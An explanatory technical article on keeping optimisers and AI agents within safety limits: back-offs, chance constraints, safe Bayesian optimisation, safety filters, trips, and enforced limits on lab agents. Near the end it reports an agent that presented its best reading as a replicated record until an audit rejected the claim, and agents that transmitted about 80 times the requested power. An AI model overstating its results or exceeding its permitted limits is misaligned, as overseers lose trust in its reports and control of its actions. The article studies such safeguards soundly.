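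*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) looked for bunching in the weights of Japanese cars. Japan set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and the targets changed in steps. Under the older rules, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg, so manufacturers could get an easier target by adding a little weight.

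The method works as follows:

1. Group the cars into bins 10 kg wide and count the cars in each bin.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the bins at the thresholds. The curve estimates how many cars each bin would contain without bunching.
3. Subtract the curve from the actual count at each threshold to find the excess.
4. Correct the curve. The excess cars would otherwise have been in lighter bins, so those bins now contain too few cars and the first curve is too low. Add the missing cars back, refit the curve and repeat until the result stops changing.
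5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reshuffling the gaps between the curve and the counts, then repeating the calculation many times.

Step 4 requires an assumption about where the excess cars came from. Ito and Sallee assumed that each had moved up by no more than one weight step, so they probably underestimated the added weight if some moved further.

From 2001 to 2008, roughly 389 cars were at the 1,520 kg threshold, 3.75 times the expected 104. The cars that moved there were on average 115 kg heavier than they would otherwise have been. Across all the thresholds, the researchers estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 per cent of cars heavier, by an average of 110 kg. These figures count versions of each model, not sales.

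When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new thresholds, which is hard to explain if manufacturers preferred certain weights for reasons unrelated to the thresholds. At a few thresholds with little data, the excess was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

The added weight worked against the purpose of the rules, because heavier cars use more fuel. They are also more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee roughly estimated that the added weight would cause 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

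The same test could show whether an optimiser's designs cluster just below a 95 °C limit. It needs many designs and a distribution that would be smooth without the limit. It can't identify which designs moved because of the limit, and if nearly all the designs are at the limit, too few remain elsewhere to estimate the smooth distribution.

### Lower the voltage until errors appear

Sometimes designers can find the real limit by crossing it. Researchers introduced a technique called Razor in 2003, which lets a processor reduce its own voltage until it starts to make mistakes. At a lower voltage, signals travel more slowly and may arrive too late. Razor detects this with a second storage circuit:

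1. At each tick of the clock, a circuit called a flip-flop stores a result.
2. A *shadow latch* stores the same signal a few nanoseconds later.
3. A comparator checks the two values. If the signal arrived late, they differ and the comparator reports an error.
4. The processor replaces the wrong value with the one from the shadow latch, discards any work based on the wrong value and continues.
5. A controller counts the errors. It lowers the voltage if there are fewer than the target and raises it if there are more.

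Das, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *A Self-Tuning DVS Processor Using Delay-Error Detection and Correction*, tested 33 chips at 120 MHz. The voltage at which a chip made its first error ranged from 1.46 to 1.76 V. Without Razor, every chip would have needed 2.04 V, which is 1.76 V for the slowest chip plus 0.10 V for high temperatures and 0.18 V for dips in the supply voltage.

One typical chip used 160.5 milliwatts at 2.04 V, 104.5 milliwatts at the voltage where its first error appeared, and 89.7 milliwatts when the researchers allowed errors in 0.1 per cent of cycles. Across all 33 chips, running at that error rate saved about 50 per cent of the energy on average. At still lower voltages, errors became so frequent that correcting them began to cancel the savings.

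Razor added less than 3 per cent to the chip's power use, because only 207 of the chip's 2,801 flip-flops needed a shadow latch. But designers still need some safety margin, because the shadow latch must always store the right value. They have to set a minimum voltage that ensures this in the worst conditions. Below that voltage, the flip-flop and its shadow latch could store the same wrong value, and the comparator would not detect the error.

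The controller also takes time to respond. When a test program switched to more demanding instructions, the error rate jumped to about 15 per cent and stayed high until the voltage had risen enough. Razor corrects these errors, so they slowed the processor but didn't affect its results.

Some newer chips detect voltage droops rather than wrong results. *Deterministic frequency boost and voltage enhancements on the POWER10 processor* describes an IBM processor that slows its cores when sensors detect a droop. This protection lets a control loop lower the normal voltage. Together with a program that adjusts the clock speed to the workload, it allows up to 15 per cent more speed and a 10 per cent lower core voltage. *Proactive power management based supply regulation with online learning* describes a test chip that learns to counter droops as it runs. It reduced the worst droop by 59 per cent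 and needed 48 times less throttling.

### When the first error is the accident

Das and colleagues explain that a timing error in Razor is "not a catastrophic failure". The processor detects the error at once, has the correct value and loses only a little time. Running at the limit is unsafe if any of these three conditions fails.

Waiting for an obviously wrong answer is a poor way to find a limit, because some errors produce results that look normal. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults, not faults caused by low voltage, in a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Only about 1 per cent of the corrupted results were infinite or "not a number", values that a program could easily recognise as wrong.

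Error correction can protect against low-voltage faults, though not always completely. *Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2025) reports that a checking algorithm fully protected the output of calculations for radio systems with many antennas, even below the voltage at which failures began. *VolTune* (2026) cites a study in which the error correction built into a programmable chip's memory fixed over 90 per cent of low-voltage faults.

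The change from safe to unsafe may also be too abrupt for a controller to follow. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) describes how GPUs shift sharply from reliable calculation to frequent errors near the minimum voltage. Samanta, Venkataraman and colleagues also point out, in *Elastic Timing Scheme for Energy-Efficient and Robust Performance*, that Razor's pauses to correct errors make it a poor choice for real-time systems, which must respond by a deadline.

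Crossing many physical limits causes damage that a controller can't undo, such as a buckled column or an internal short circuit in a battery. Engineers can look for such a limit by testing spare parts until they fail, but the result applies only to the conditions they tested.

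## Giving the optimiser tighter limits than the real ones

If crossing a limit would buckle a column or short-circuit a battery, the designer has to keep the optimiser away from it. The simplest way is to write a stricter limit into the problem. If the processor's real limit is 95 °C and the problem sets it at 90 °C, the optimiser will still go all the way to 90 °C, but the remaining 5 °C is outside the feasible set, so the search can't use it. The designer chooses the size of that gap and can match it to the errors in the model and the sensors.

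### Calculating a back-off

Engineers who control chemical processes call this reduction a *back-off*. If the real limit is g(x) ≤ 0, the optimiser gets g(x) + b ≤ 0 instead, where b is the back-off.

Suppose the errors in the processor's predicted temperature are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 °C. For the chance of exceeding 95 °C to be no more than 1 per cent, the predicted temperature has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations below the limit, so the back-off is about 4.7 °C. With the original cooler, the optimiser then settles at a predicted 90.3 °C and 3.04 GHz, which is about 0.1 GHz, or 3 per cent, slower than at 95 °C.

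| Permitted chance of exceeding 95 °C | Back-off | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 °C | 56 MHz (1.8%) |
| 1% | 4.7 °C | 104 MHz (3.3%) |
| 0.1% | 6.2 °C | 139 MHz (4.4%) |
| One in a million | 9.5 °C | 217 MHz (6.9%) |

The last row is the least reliable because it depends on the far end of the bell curve, where a few hundred measurements can't show whether real errors follow the curve.

Because of the optimiser's curse, these back-offs are also too small if the optimiser picks the best of several predictions. If three chip layouts really run equally hot, a back-off of 4.7 °C leaves a 3 per cent chance that the chosen layout exceeds the limit. With 10 layouts, the chance is almost 10 per cent.

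A back-off may have to cover deliberate changes as well as errors. Gene Bunin, in *Constraint Back-Offs for Safe, Sufficient Excitation*, considers experimenters who vary the settings around a starting point to learn how a system responds. No variation will cross the limit if

b ≥ r·√(κ₁² + κ₂² + …)

where r is the largest distance from the starting point and κᵢ is the fastest that the limited quantity can change with setting i. The processor heats up by at most about 184 °C per volt in the relevant range, so varying its voltage by up to 10 mV requires a back-off of about 1.8 °C. Bunin warns that very cautious values of κ can make the required back-off impossible to meet.

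Equipment also changes with age. Bunin, François and Bonvin (2018), in *Implementation techniques for the SCFO experimental optimization framework*, add an allowance that grows with the time since the last measurement. If dust could make the chip run hotter by up to 2 °C a year, a six-month-old measurement needs an extra 1 °C of allowance. Once the allowance exceeds the headroom, even keeping the current settings may be unsafe, and the paper suggests going back to an earlier setting that had more headroom.

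### Chance constraints, robust limits and scenarios

The 1 per cent target is an example of a *chance constraint*. If w stands for everything uncertain, such as the error in a prediction, and ε is the permitted probability of breaking the limit, the constraint is

P[g(x, w) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − ε

To calculate this probability, the designer has to know how the errors are distributed.

*Robust optimisation*, the approach behind the robust solutions in the NETLIB study, needs only the range of possible errors, W:

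g(x, w) ≤ 0 for every w in W

If the chip is never more than 6 °C hotter than predicted, setting the optimiser's limit 6 °C below the real one prevents every violation and lowers the clock speed by about 135 MHz. The guarantee no longer holds if an error falls outside the assumed range, W, so designers may choose a wide range and lose more performance.

The *scenario approach* replaces the distribution with examples. The designer collects N cases, w₁ to w_N, and requires the solution to meet the limit in all of them:

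g(x, wᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Suppose a designer tests N processors picked at random and chooses the highest voltage at which all of them stay within 95 °C. The next processor will exceed the limit only if it runs hotter than all the others, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1), or one half if the designer tested only one.

The designer may also want to know what share of all chips will run too hot. That share can exceed ε only if all N test chips came from the coolest 1 − ε of chips, which has a probability of (1 − ε)^N. After 459 tests, the designer can be 99 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of chips will exceed the limit.

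Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved a general version of this result in 2008. More decision variables require more cases, because they give the optimiser more ways to fit its solution to those particular cases. With 10 variables, the same guarantee requires nearly 1,900 cases. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) lists conditions for the result, including that every such problem has a solution. The objective and limits must also be convex, and the cases must be independent and come from the same distribution as the conditions the system will face.

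The last condition can fail if the decision changes the errors. For example, errors measured at 1.20 V may not represent those at 1.28 V. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies this problem of decisions that change the errors.

The solution still ends up on a limit, now set by the worst of the sampled cases. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) calls a case a *support constraint* if removing it would change the solution, and notes that such constraints are always active. In the processor example, the hottest test chip alone determines the voltage, so one faulty chip in the sample could slow down every chip the company sells.

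### Back-offs for a learned controller

A controller that makes a series of decisions has no simple formula for its back-off, because an action now can cause a violation hours later. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, found suitable back-offs by trial and error in simulation:

1. Train one neural network to predict the future reward of each action. For each limit, train another to predict the worst violation at any later time.
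2. Let the controller choose the action with the highest predicted reward, provided that each predicted violation plus its back-off is at most zero.
3. Simulate 1,000 runs with randomly varied conditions and count how many stay within the limits.
4. Adjust the back-offs and repeat until the share of safe runs reaches the target.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated processes. In the first, bacteria produce a blue pigment, with limits on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of pigment to bacteria. In the second, a chemical reactor's temperature must stay below 420 K (147 °C) and its volume below 800 litres. The target was for 99 per cent of pigment runs and 90 per cent of reactor runs to be safe. They compared the results with those of a predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model and here assumed average conditions.

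| Process | Controller | Runs that broke a limit | Output (model's units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment | Learned, no back-off | 82% | 0.169 |
| Pigment | Learned, with back-off | 1% | 0.166 |
| Pigment | Predictive | 53% | 0.168 |
| Reactor | Learned, no back-off | 44% | 680 |
| Reactor | Learned, with back-off | 9% | 532 |
| Reactor | Predictive | 66% | 714 |

The back-offs reduced pigment output by about 2 per cent and reactor output by about 22 per cent, even though the reactor's safety target was looser. A small back-off reduces performance by roughly its size multiplied by the limit's shadow price. For the processor, a back-off of 4.7 °C at 22 MHz per degree gives a loss of 103 MHz, close to the exact 104. The reactor may have lost more because it needed larger back-offs or because its limits had higher shadow prices.

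Pan and colleagues set and tested the back-offs in simulation, so the results show that the method works when real conditions vary as they do in the model. A plant whose reactions ran faster than any in the model would need larger back-offs.

### A back-off for an approximate battery model

The model itself may be the main source of error. In *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems*, Kandel, Park and Moura (2021) wanted to charge a simulated battery quickly at 8 °C without lithium plating. Plating starts when an internal voltage called the side-reaction overpotential falls below zero. A detailed model with 2,687 variables can calculate this voltage but takes too long to run during a charge, so they trained a small neural network to predict it.

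The researchers measured the network's errors on data it had not seen in training. Those errors were only a sample, so they considered every distribution within a certain distance of the measured one and calculated a back-off that would hold for the worst of them. In the formula they used, this distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements, so four times as much data halves it.

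The resulting back-off was about 0.02 V. It lengthened the charge from 32.35 to 34.1 minutes and kept the voltage above zero throughout, whereas without it the voltage fell as much as 0.0082 V below zero. An aggressive constant-current, constant-voltage (CC-CV) charge took 30.6 minutes, but the voltage fell as much as 0.12 V below zero.

The back-off was more than twice as large as the violation it removed, since it also had to cover errors that did not occur in that charge. It still did not cover every possible error, because Kandel and colleagues allowed a 10 per cent risk of a violation, and their test data suggested the network could occasionally be wrong by much more than 0.02 V.

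### Barrier methods

A *barrier* is the kind of penalty mentioned earlier that rises steeply on the permitted side of a limit. A common version is to maximise

r(x) + η·log(h(x))

where r is the original objective, h is the headroom and η sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls without bound as the headroom approaches zero, so a solution exactly on the limit would have an infinitely bad score.

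Suppose again that each extra degree adds one point of speed. The barrier subtracts η/(95 − T) points per degree, so the best temperature is where this equals 1, which is η degrees below the 95 °C limit. With η = 5, the processor runs at 90 °C. Weakening the barrier to η = 1 raises this to 94 °C, and η = 0.1 raises it to 94.9 °C.

Solvers often weaken the barrier in stages to get closer to the best permitted solution. The barrier still keeps the search within the limit, but the final design has almost no headroom. A designer who wants headroom has to stop weakening the barrier or add a back-off.

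The headroom a barrier leaves also depends on how much the extra performance is worth, whereas a back-off stays the same size. If each degree adds two points instead of one, the same barrier leaves half as much headroom.

### A guarantee for every step of training

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier to train language models. People judge a model's replies, and the program adjusts the model to produce more of those they prefer. The aim is to make the replies as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmlessness score above a threshold. With existing methods, the score can fall below the threshold for a while before training settles, which matters if people see replies from the model during that time.

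Each update works as follows:

1. Use people's judgements to estimate the headroom above each threshold, and subtract an allowance for error. A lower estimate makes the barrier push harder.
2. Make small random changes to the model and ask people to compare the replies, to find out which changes improve the scores.
3. Change the model in the direction that improves helpfulness plus the barrier term, in a step small enough that no threshold loses more than half its headroom.

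The researchers prove that, with high probability, the headroom never falls below c·η during training, or below half of that for the randomly changed versions. The proof relies on these assumptions, among others:

- Training starts from a model that is known to meet every threshold with some headroom.
- A small change to the model's parameters has a limited effect on its behaviour.
- Whenever some scores are close to their thresholds, there is a change that raises all of them.
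- People's answers depend on the true scores through a known formula.

The guaranteed headroom can be tiny. By the paper's formula, c is at most about 0.08 with one threshold and 0.00001 with three. Getting closer to the best possible helpfulness requires a weaker barrier, which reduces the guaranteed headroom in proportion. Halving the remaining gap in helpfulness can take roughly 256 times as many human judgements.

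In a small artificial problem with three thresholds, the method never broke a limit, while 67 to 69 per cent of an existing method's versions did. Chen and colleagues then used simulated human judgements to train eight parameters added to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Their method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 and stayed above the threshold throughout. The existing method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its versions were below the threshold.

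The guarantee applies to the average score, so a model that meets the limit can still produce some harmful replies. The guarantee also protects people only as well as the harmlessness score measures actual harm.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation may try dangerous settings to find out how good they are. *SafeOpt*, which researchers introduced in 2015, tries only settings that its model identifies as safe:

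1. Start with a few settings that are already known to be safe, called the *initial safe set*.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. Its prediction μ and standard deviation σ give each setting a range from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β sets the width of these *confidence bounds*.
3. Add a new setting to the safe set if it would be safe even in the worst case. This takes the pessimistic end of the range at a nearby safe setting and assumes that conditions worsen at the fastest possible rate on the way to the new one.
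4. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might allow the set to expand. Try whichever of these is the most uncertain.
5. Add the result and return to step 2.

Suppose the processor is known to be safe at 1.20 V, where a sensor accurate to within 1 °C reads 80.4 °C. The real temperature could be 81.4 °C, which is 13.6 °C below the limit of 95 °C. If the temperature rises by at most 200 °C per volt, the voltage can safely rise by 0.068 V, to 1.268 V. If the sensor reads 91.7 °C there, the same calculation permits 1.279 V, and then 1.280 V. The steps keep getting smaller, and the search stops at a reading of about 94 °C because it always allows 1 °C for sensor error.

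The Gaussian process can predict more precisely by combining many results, but SafeOpt is then safe only if the confidence bounds are wide enough. The theory sets β using the function's *norm*, which is larger for functions that vary more. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, report that most practical applications fix β at a value such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee. They cite a 2019 study that attributed safety violations to wrong settings in the Gaussian process. They add that a fixed β may still make the search usefully cautious.

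Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how often such choices go wrong. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function for each of three versions:

| How the researchers set β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated, with the norm set far too low | 1,338 |
| Calculated, with the correct norm | 0 |

The calculated versions were supposed to be unsafe in at most 100 runs, or 1 per cent. The exact rates depend on the function. In a separate test of 100 functions with β fixed at 2, the true function went outside the confidence bounds in 27 per cent of cases on average, but the rate varied widely between functions.

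Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work out the correct norm from what engineers usually know about a machine. Setting it very high can make the confidence bounds so wide that the search never leaves the initial safe set. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates an upper limit for the norm from the data, with statistical guarantees.

LoSBO, the alternative from Fiedler and colleagues, determines the safe set as in the processor example, using only the largest possible sensor error and the fastest possible rate of change. The Gaussian process only affects which safe setting the search tries next, so a bad choice of β can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. An engineer is more likely to know that a chip heats up by at most 200 °C per volt than to know the norm of its temperature function. But if the true maximum is 400 °C per volt, LoSBO can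 also be unsafe, and measuring that maximum on the real machine requires trials that must themselves be safe.

Even when configured correctly, SafeOpt can miss the best solution. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) explains that it can reach only those settings that a series of safe steps connects to the initial safe set, so it cannot reach a better setting on the other side of an unsafe region. Castell Blasco and Bouton applied the method to simulated mobile phone antennas, where testing one setting on a real network can take a day, and added data from similar antennas at the start. In one example, this gave the search three separate safe regions to explore. The benefit depends on how similar the antennas are, and misleading data could make an unsafe setting look safe.

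### The cost of a safety margin

The performance lost to a back-off is easier to see than the safety gained. The processor's designer can calculate that a 4.7 °C back-off slows every chip by 104 MHz. It also keeps about 49 more chips in every 100 below 95 °C, but nobody notices when a chip doesn't overheat. Motherboard makers who exceeded Intel's power limits faced a similar imbalance, because reviewers could measure the extra speed at once, while any additional wear took months to appear.

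Choosing a target probability also means judging how much performance to give up to avoid a violation. One more degree of back-off would cut the chance of exceeding 95 °C from 1 per cent to about 0.24 per cent and lower the clock speed by another 23 MHz. A designer who stays at 1 per cent has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the extra protection is worth less than 23 MHz. That may be reasonable if overheating only makes the chip age slightly faster, but not if it could start a fire.

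A designer can get some of the speed back in two ways. If a better model halved the standard deviation of the error to 1 °C, the back-off for a 1 per cent risk would shrink to 2.3 °C and the chip would gain about 53 MHz. Accepting a 10 per cent risk with the old model would gain almost as much, 48 MHz, and would need no new measurements. The two chips would perform nearly the same in a speed test, but the second would be ten times as likely to exceed its limit. The designer can show this difference by recording the error and the target probability behind each back-off, and changing the back-off only when one of those figures changes.

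The optimiser must also have no control over the back-off. If the search could choose the back-off b and scored only speed, the best value would be zero. In Pan and colleagues' method, the controller is optimised for reward, while a separate calculation sets the back-offs from the share of safe runs.

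## Protection that does not depend on the optimiser

A back-off works only if the optimiser keeps to the tighter limit. A programming error or a badly trained controller can still produce a command that takes the chip past 95 °C. Designers therefore add components that check the commands or act on the equipment directly, regardless of the optimiser's objective.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* sits between the optimiser and the equipment and handles each command in three steps:

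1. The optimiser proposes an action, such as a power level.
2. The filter predicts the effect and tests whether the system would remain in a *safe set*, which contains the states from which it can stay within its limits.
3. If the action passes, the filter sends it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest permitted action.

The safe set is often smaller than the set of states that currently meet the limits. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop. If it is heading for a wall 1 metre away, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision.

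Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For a temperature limit, h can be the headroom in degrees. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −λh

where dh/dt is how fast h would change under that action and λ is a positive constant. The headroom may shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this condition in an equivalent form.

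Suppose the invented processor with its original cooler heats up at a rate of (30 + 0.5P − T)/10 °C per second, where P is its power in watts and T its temperature. At 90 °C, h is 5, so with λ at 0.2 per second the condition allows the chip to heat up by at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 °C per second. If the optimiser proposes 160 W, which would heat the chip by 2 °C per second, the filter reduces the power to 140 W, which heats it by 1 °C per second. At 94 °C the filter would allow 132 W, and at 95 °C only 130 W, which holds the temperature steady.

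Zhao and colleagues point out that a corrected action always lies on the boundary of the set of permitted actions. This is because the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposal. In the example, the chip still has 5 °C of headroom when the filter picks 140 W. But if the optimiser keeps proposing 160 W, the filter picks the largest permitted power every time, and after 10 seconds the chip is at 94.3 °C. The filter's own limit therefore needs a margin for sensor and model errors, and the designer can calculate this margin like any other back-off.

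The filter must also allow for the time between corrections. If it acted only once every 10 seconds, the processor would run at 140 W for the whole interval and reach 96.3 °C. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated robot that started outside the safe set. A filter designed for continuous control let the danger rise sharply about halfway through the test. When the filter checked where the robot would be at the next time step, the danger fell steadily until the robot was safe. For robots that must avoid obstacles, their design rule adds a margin larger than the distance the robot can close in one step. A robot that approaches at up to 2 metres per second and updates its action every tenth of a second needs a margin of more than 0.2 metres.

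The filter tests actions in a simulator, so it does not need equations for how the robot moves. It searches in several directions from the proposed action, doubling the distance until it finds a permitted one. It then narrows the search to find the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and replaces the proposed action with the nearest boundary point it has found.

The researchers added this filter to a reinforcement-learning program in eight simulated environments, where a robot had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. With the filter, the program committed no violations, and its reward ranged from 73 to 108 per cent of what it earned without the filter. Two methods that learn from experience to avoid violations, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, broke the limits even when set to allow no violations. An older filter, which assumed that an action's effect on safety was linear,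 also failed to prevent violations.

The successful filter made its predictions with the same simulator that moved the robot, so they were exact. A filter on a real robot would not have this advantage. The proof of safety also assumes that at most one obstacle is close enough to matter at a time.

A filter that corrects a bad optimiser's actions can also hide its faults. If training does not penalise corrections, the optimiser may keep proposing forbidden actions, leaving the equipment dependent on the filter at every step. A log of how often the filter intervenes, and by how much, would show this dependence.

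### Trips and interlocks

A safety filter can fail if its model or its sensors are wrong. A trip needs only one measurement, one threshold and one action, such as cutting the power. An *interlock* blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, it can keep a high-voltage supply off while the cabinet door is open.

The international standard IEC 61511 covers automatic safety systems in chemical plants, refineries and other process industries. Under the standard, the ordinary control system must be separate enough from the safety system that a fault in one does not disable the other. The safety system usually has its own sensors, logic, and valve or circuit breaker.

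Suppose a temperature sensor sticks at 80 °C. The controller keeps adding heat because the reading stays below the limit, and a trip that uses the same sensor never acts. If the control system fails once in 10 years and an independent trip fails one time in 100, both fail together about once in 1,000 years. But if a shared sensor causes one in ten control failures, both fail together about once in 90 years.

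The optimiser must also be unable to change the threshold, as with the networking device described earlier, whose internal trip no software can alter.

### What happens when a plant runs close to a trip

A trip gives the best protection when it rarely has to act. Suppose a trip shuts a plant down at 105 °C, and the plant's highest temperature each day varies with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the daily peaks average 99 °C, the trip shuts the plant down about once every two years. If an optimiser raises the average to 101 °C, the trip shuts it down about eight times a year.

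Most of these shutdowns would look unnecessary, because nothing had broken, and each would reduce production. The staff would have a reason to raise the threshold. Raising it to 107 °C would bring the plant back to only one shutdown every two years, but it would also remove 2 °C of the gap that allows for the delay before a shutdown takes effect. The optimiser could then raise the average to 103 °C, and the frequent shutdowns would return.

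Frequent shutdowns give the trip more chances to fail, even if nobody changes the threshold. If the trip fails one time in 100, the temperature passes 105 °C without a shutdown about once in 200 years when the average peak is 99 °C, and about once in 12 years when the average peak is 101 °C.

The designer can prevent this by giving the optimiser a limit well below the trip, or by subtracting the cost of each shutdown from its score. It also helps if changes to the threshold need approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the extra production.

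### Limits on the size of each step

To build filters and trips, designers need to know which states are dangerous, but a limit on the size of each change helps even when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues, 2026) applies such limits to LANSCE, a particle accelerator at Los Alamos. LANSCE uses radio waves to accelerate hydrogen ions through a series of metal tanks. The best settings for the strength and phase (timing) of these waves drift with temperature and wear. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can propose large jumps between settings that could destabilise or damage the accelerator.

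The researchers first compared three versions of Bayesian optimisation in simulation. One was the ordinary version, one gave less weight to distant settings, and one could not change any setting by more than 0.2 degrees or 0.2 per cent at a time. They then simulated each version's average best settings without measurement noise. With the ordinary version's settings, 81.6 per cent of the particles reached the end of the accelerator, compared with 83.0 per cent for the version that discouraged large steps and 82.3 per cent for the one that banned them. Taking smaller steps did not worsen the result in this test.

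On the real accelerator, the operators' safety rules were much stricter. Each step could change the phase by at most 0.05 degrees and the strength by at most 0.02 per cent, within total ranges of 1.0 degree and 0.25 per cent, so crossing the whole phase range would take at least 20 steps. The search used Bayesian optimisation for the first 50 trials, then switched to *extremum seeking*, which makes small, continuous changes to each setting and drifts towards lower beam loss.

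The researchers made six runs of 200 trials, each with a different set of earlier data. Over the last 20 trials, beam loss averaged 24 to 26 per cent below its starting value. The current that reached the end stayed within about 2 per cent of its starting value, so the search had not cut losses by sending through a much weaker beam.

Three of the runs relied on a month or more of old data, and their losses rose to between 13 and 23 per cent above the starting value before they fell. Each step was within the limit, but many small steps in a bad direction still add up. A step limit gives people or an automatic trip time to react. If each step can raise a chip's temperature by at most 0.5 °C and an operator needs six steps to notice and stop the search, 3 °C of headroom covers the delay.

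Leon and colleagues made only one run with each data set, so some of the differences between runs may be due to chance. The method's only safety measures were the step and range limits, and the researchers say that real-world use would need more attention to safety.

### From data-centre cooling to AI agents

In 2018, Google announced that it had given an AI system direct control of the cooling in some of its data centres, with several kinds of protection. An earlier version, from 2016, had only recommended settings for staff to apply. Every five minutes, the new system used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions whose effects were too uncertain and chose the most efficient remaining action within limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system checked each instruction against a separate set of limits, and the operators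 could take back control at any time.

Google reported that energy savings grew from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months. It said it had deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. In 2022, researchers from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported trials of a similar controller at two other sites, where it saved about 9 and 13 per cent.

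These controllers chose values for a fixed list of settings. An agent built on a language model can also write programs, decide which experiment to run next and report its own results, so researchers have to restrict more than the settings.

Four projects from 2026 show how designers provide this protection. Reed and colleagues had an agent set up a spectrometer. Penkov, Fu and colleagues had one write the instructions for a machine that coats glass with thin films (*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*). Shah, Sara and colleagues tested agents on a bench of radio equipment (*LoopHIL*). Joo and Kim let agents adjust an industrial air-handling plant (*Narrow and Deep*).

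| Equipment | What the agent could control | What enforced the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrometer (Reed and colleagues) | Instrument settings within agreed ranges | A fixed program that checks every proposed experiment |
| Coating machine (Penkov and colleagues) | Recipes, but no direct commands to devices | Control software that checks the agent's access level on every command and applies interlocks |
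| Radio bench (Shah and colleagues) | Transmitter settings and device software | Code that calculates power, frequency and transmission time before a command reaches a device |
| Air-handling plant (Joo and Kim) | One setting per run | A program that checks the range, the step size, the total change and the waiting time between changes |

In the spectrometer project, the researchers and the agent set the ranges at levels the equipment could sustain, below its absolute maximum. A search may spend hours at a limit, and an amplifier that can survive 20 W for a second may overheat after ten minutes at 15 W. An overnight search using that amplifier therefore needs a limit below 15 W.

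The checking program also rejected any experiment with a missing setting, because filling the gap with a default value could have started an experiment nobody intended. The laboratory's ordinary control program, which contains no AI, then ran the approved experiments.

### The 20.8-hour NMR campaign

The spectrometer uses nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies atomic nuclei by the radio frequency at which they respond in a magnetic field. This spectrometer measures less than a nanolitre of water with a diamond sensor. Setting it up takes an expert about 10 hours of focused work. Reed and colleagues gave the agent an ordered list of eight tasks, limits on the strength, length and energy of the pulses, and a budget of 36 hours. The agent had to find the magnetic field, the resonance frequencies and the pulse settings itself.

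The agent ran 151 experiments unsupervised in 20.8 hours and made its first scored measurement after 3.2 hours. The score rewarded measuring a frequency precisely and quickly. The scoring program calculated precision from the larger of the predicted uncertainty and the actual scatter of the readings, so the agent could not improve its score with readings that happened to agree closely.

The score rose from 0.74 to 2.51. In the best experiment, the uncertainty was 0.97 Hz after 10 minutes of measurement. The agent reported this as a record that it had replicated, but an independent audit rejected the claim. The agent had run ten experiments with identical settings, and their uncertainties ranged from 0.97 to 2.1 Hz, with a median of 1.47 Hz. Equipment drift had limited the precision of all but the best one. Reed and colleagues therefore report the median as well.

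The program that checked the settings could not have caught this mistake, because all ten experiments were within the limits. The audit could catch it because it recalculated all 34 scores from the raw data. The agent had access to the same results but reported the most favourable reading of them.

### What the limits caught and what they missed

The radio bench gives the most direct comparison of agents with and without enforced limits. Shah and colleagues gave six language models four tasks each, first with ordinary programming tools and then with their own system, LoopHIL. In the simplest task, the agent had to transmit a plain signal at 1 milliwatt. With ordinary tools, some agents transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above this, or roughly 80 times the requested power, while every run with LoopHIL used the requested power.

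LoopHIL also raised the share of completed tasks from 54 to 79 per cent. This increase is weak evidence about the effect of the limits themselves, because the system also gave the agents better tools, measurements and expert notes. But it shows that agents can complete more tasks while working within enforced limits.

LoopHIL calculates a device's emissions from the settings its software declares. If the software transmitted something different, this check could miss it. A separate power meter that cut off the transmitter would cover that case.

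A check that is looser than the real requirement can pass a design that fails in use. In a further test, the researchers asked the agents to reduce the power consumption of a small radio tag after getting it to work. Completion of the radio tag task with LoopHIL fell from 83 to 17 per cent. The agents had less time to get the tag working, and their power savings could shift its timing. LoopHIL's own test accepted larger timing errors than the commercial receiver did, so a tag could pass the test while the receiver picked up nothing.

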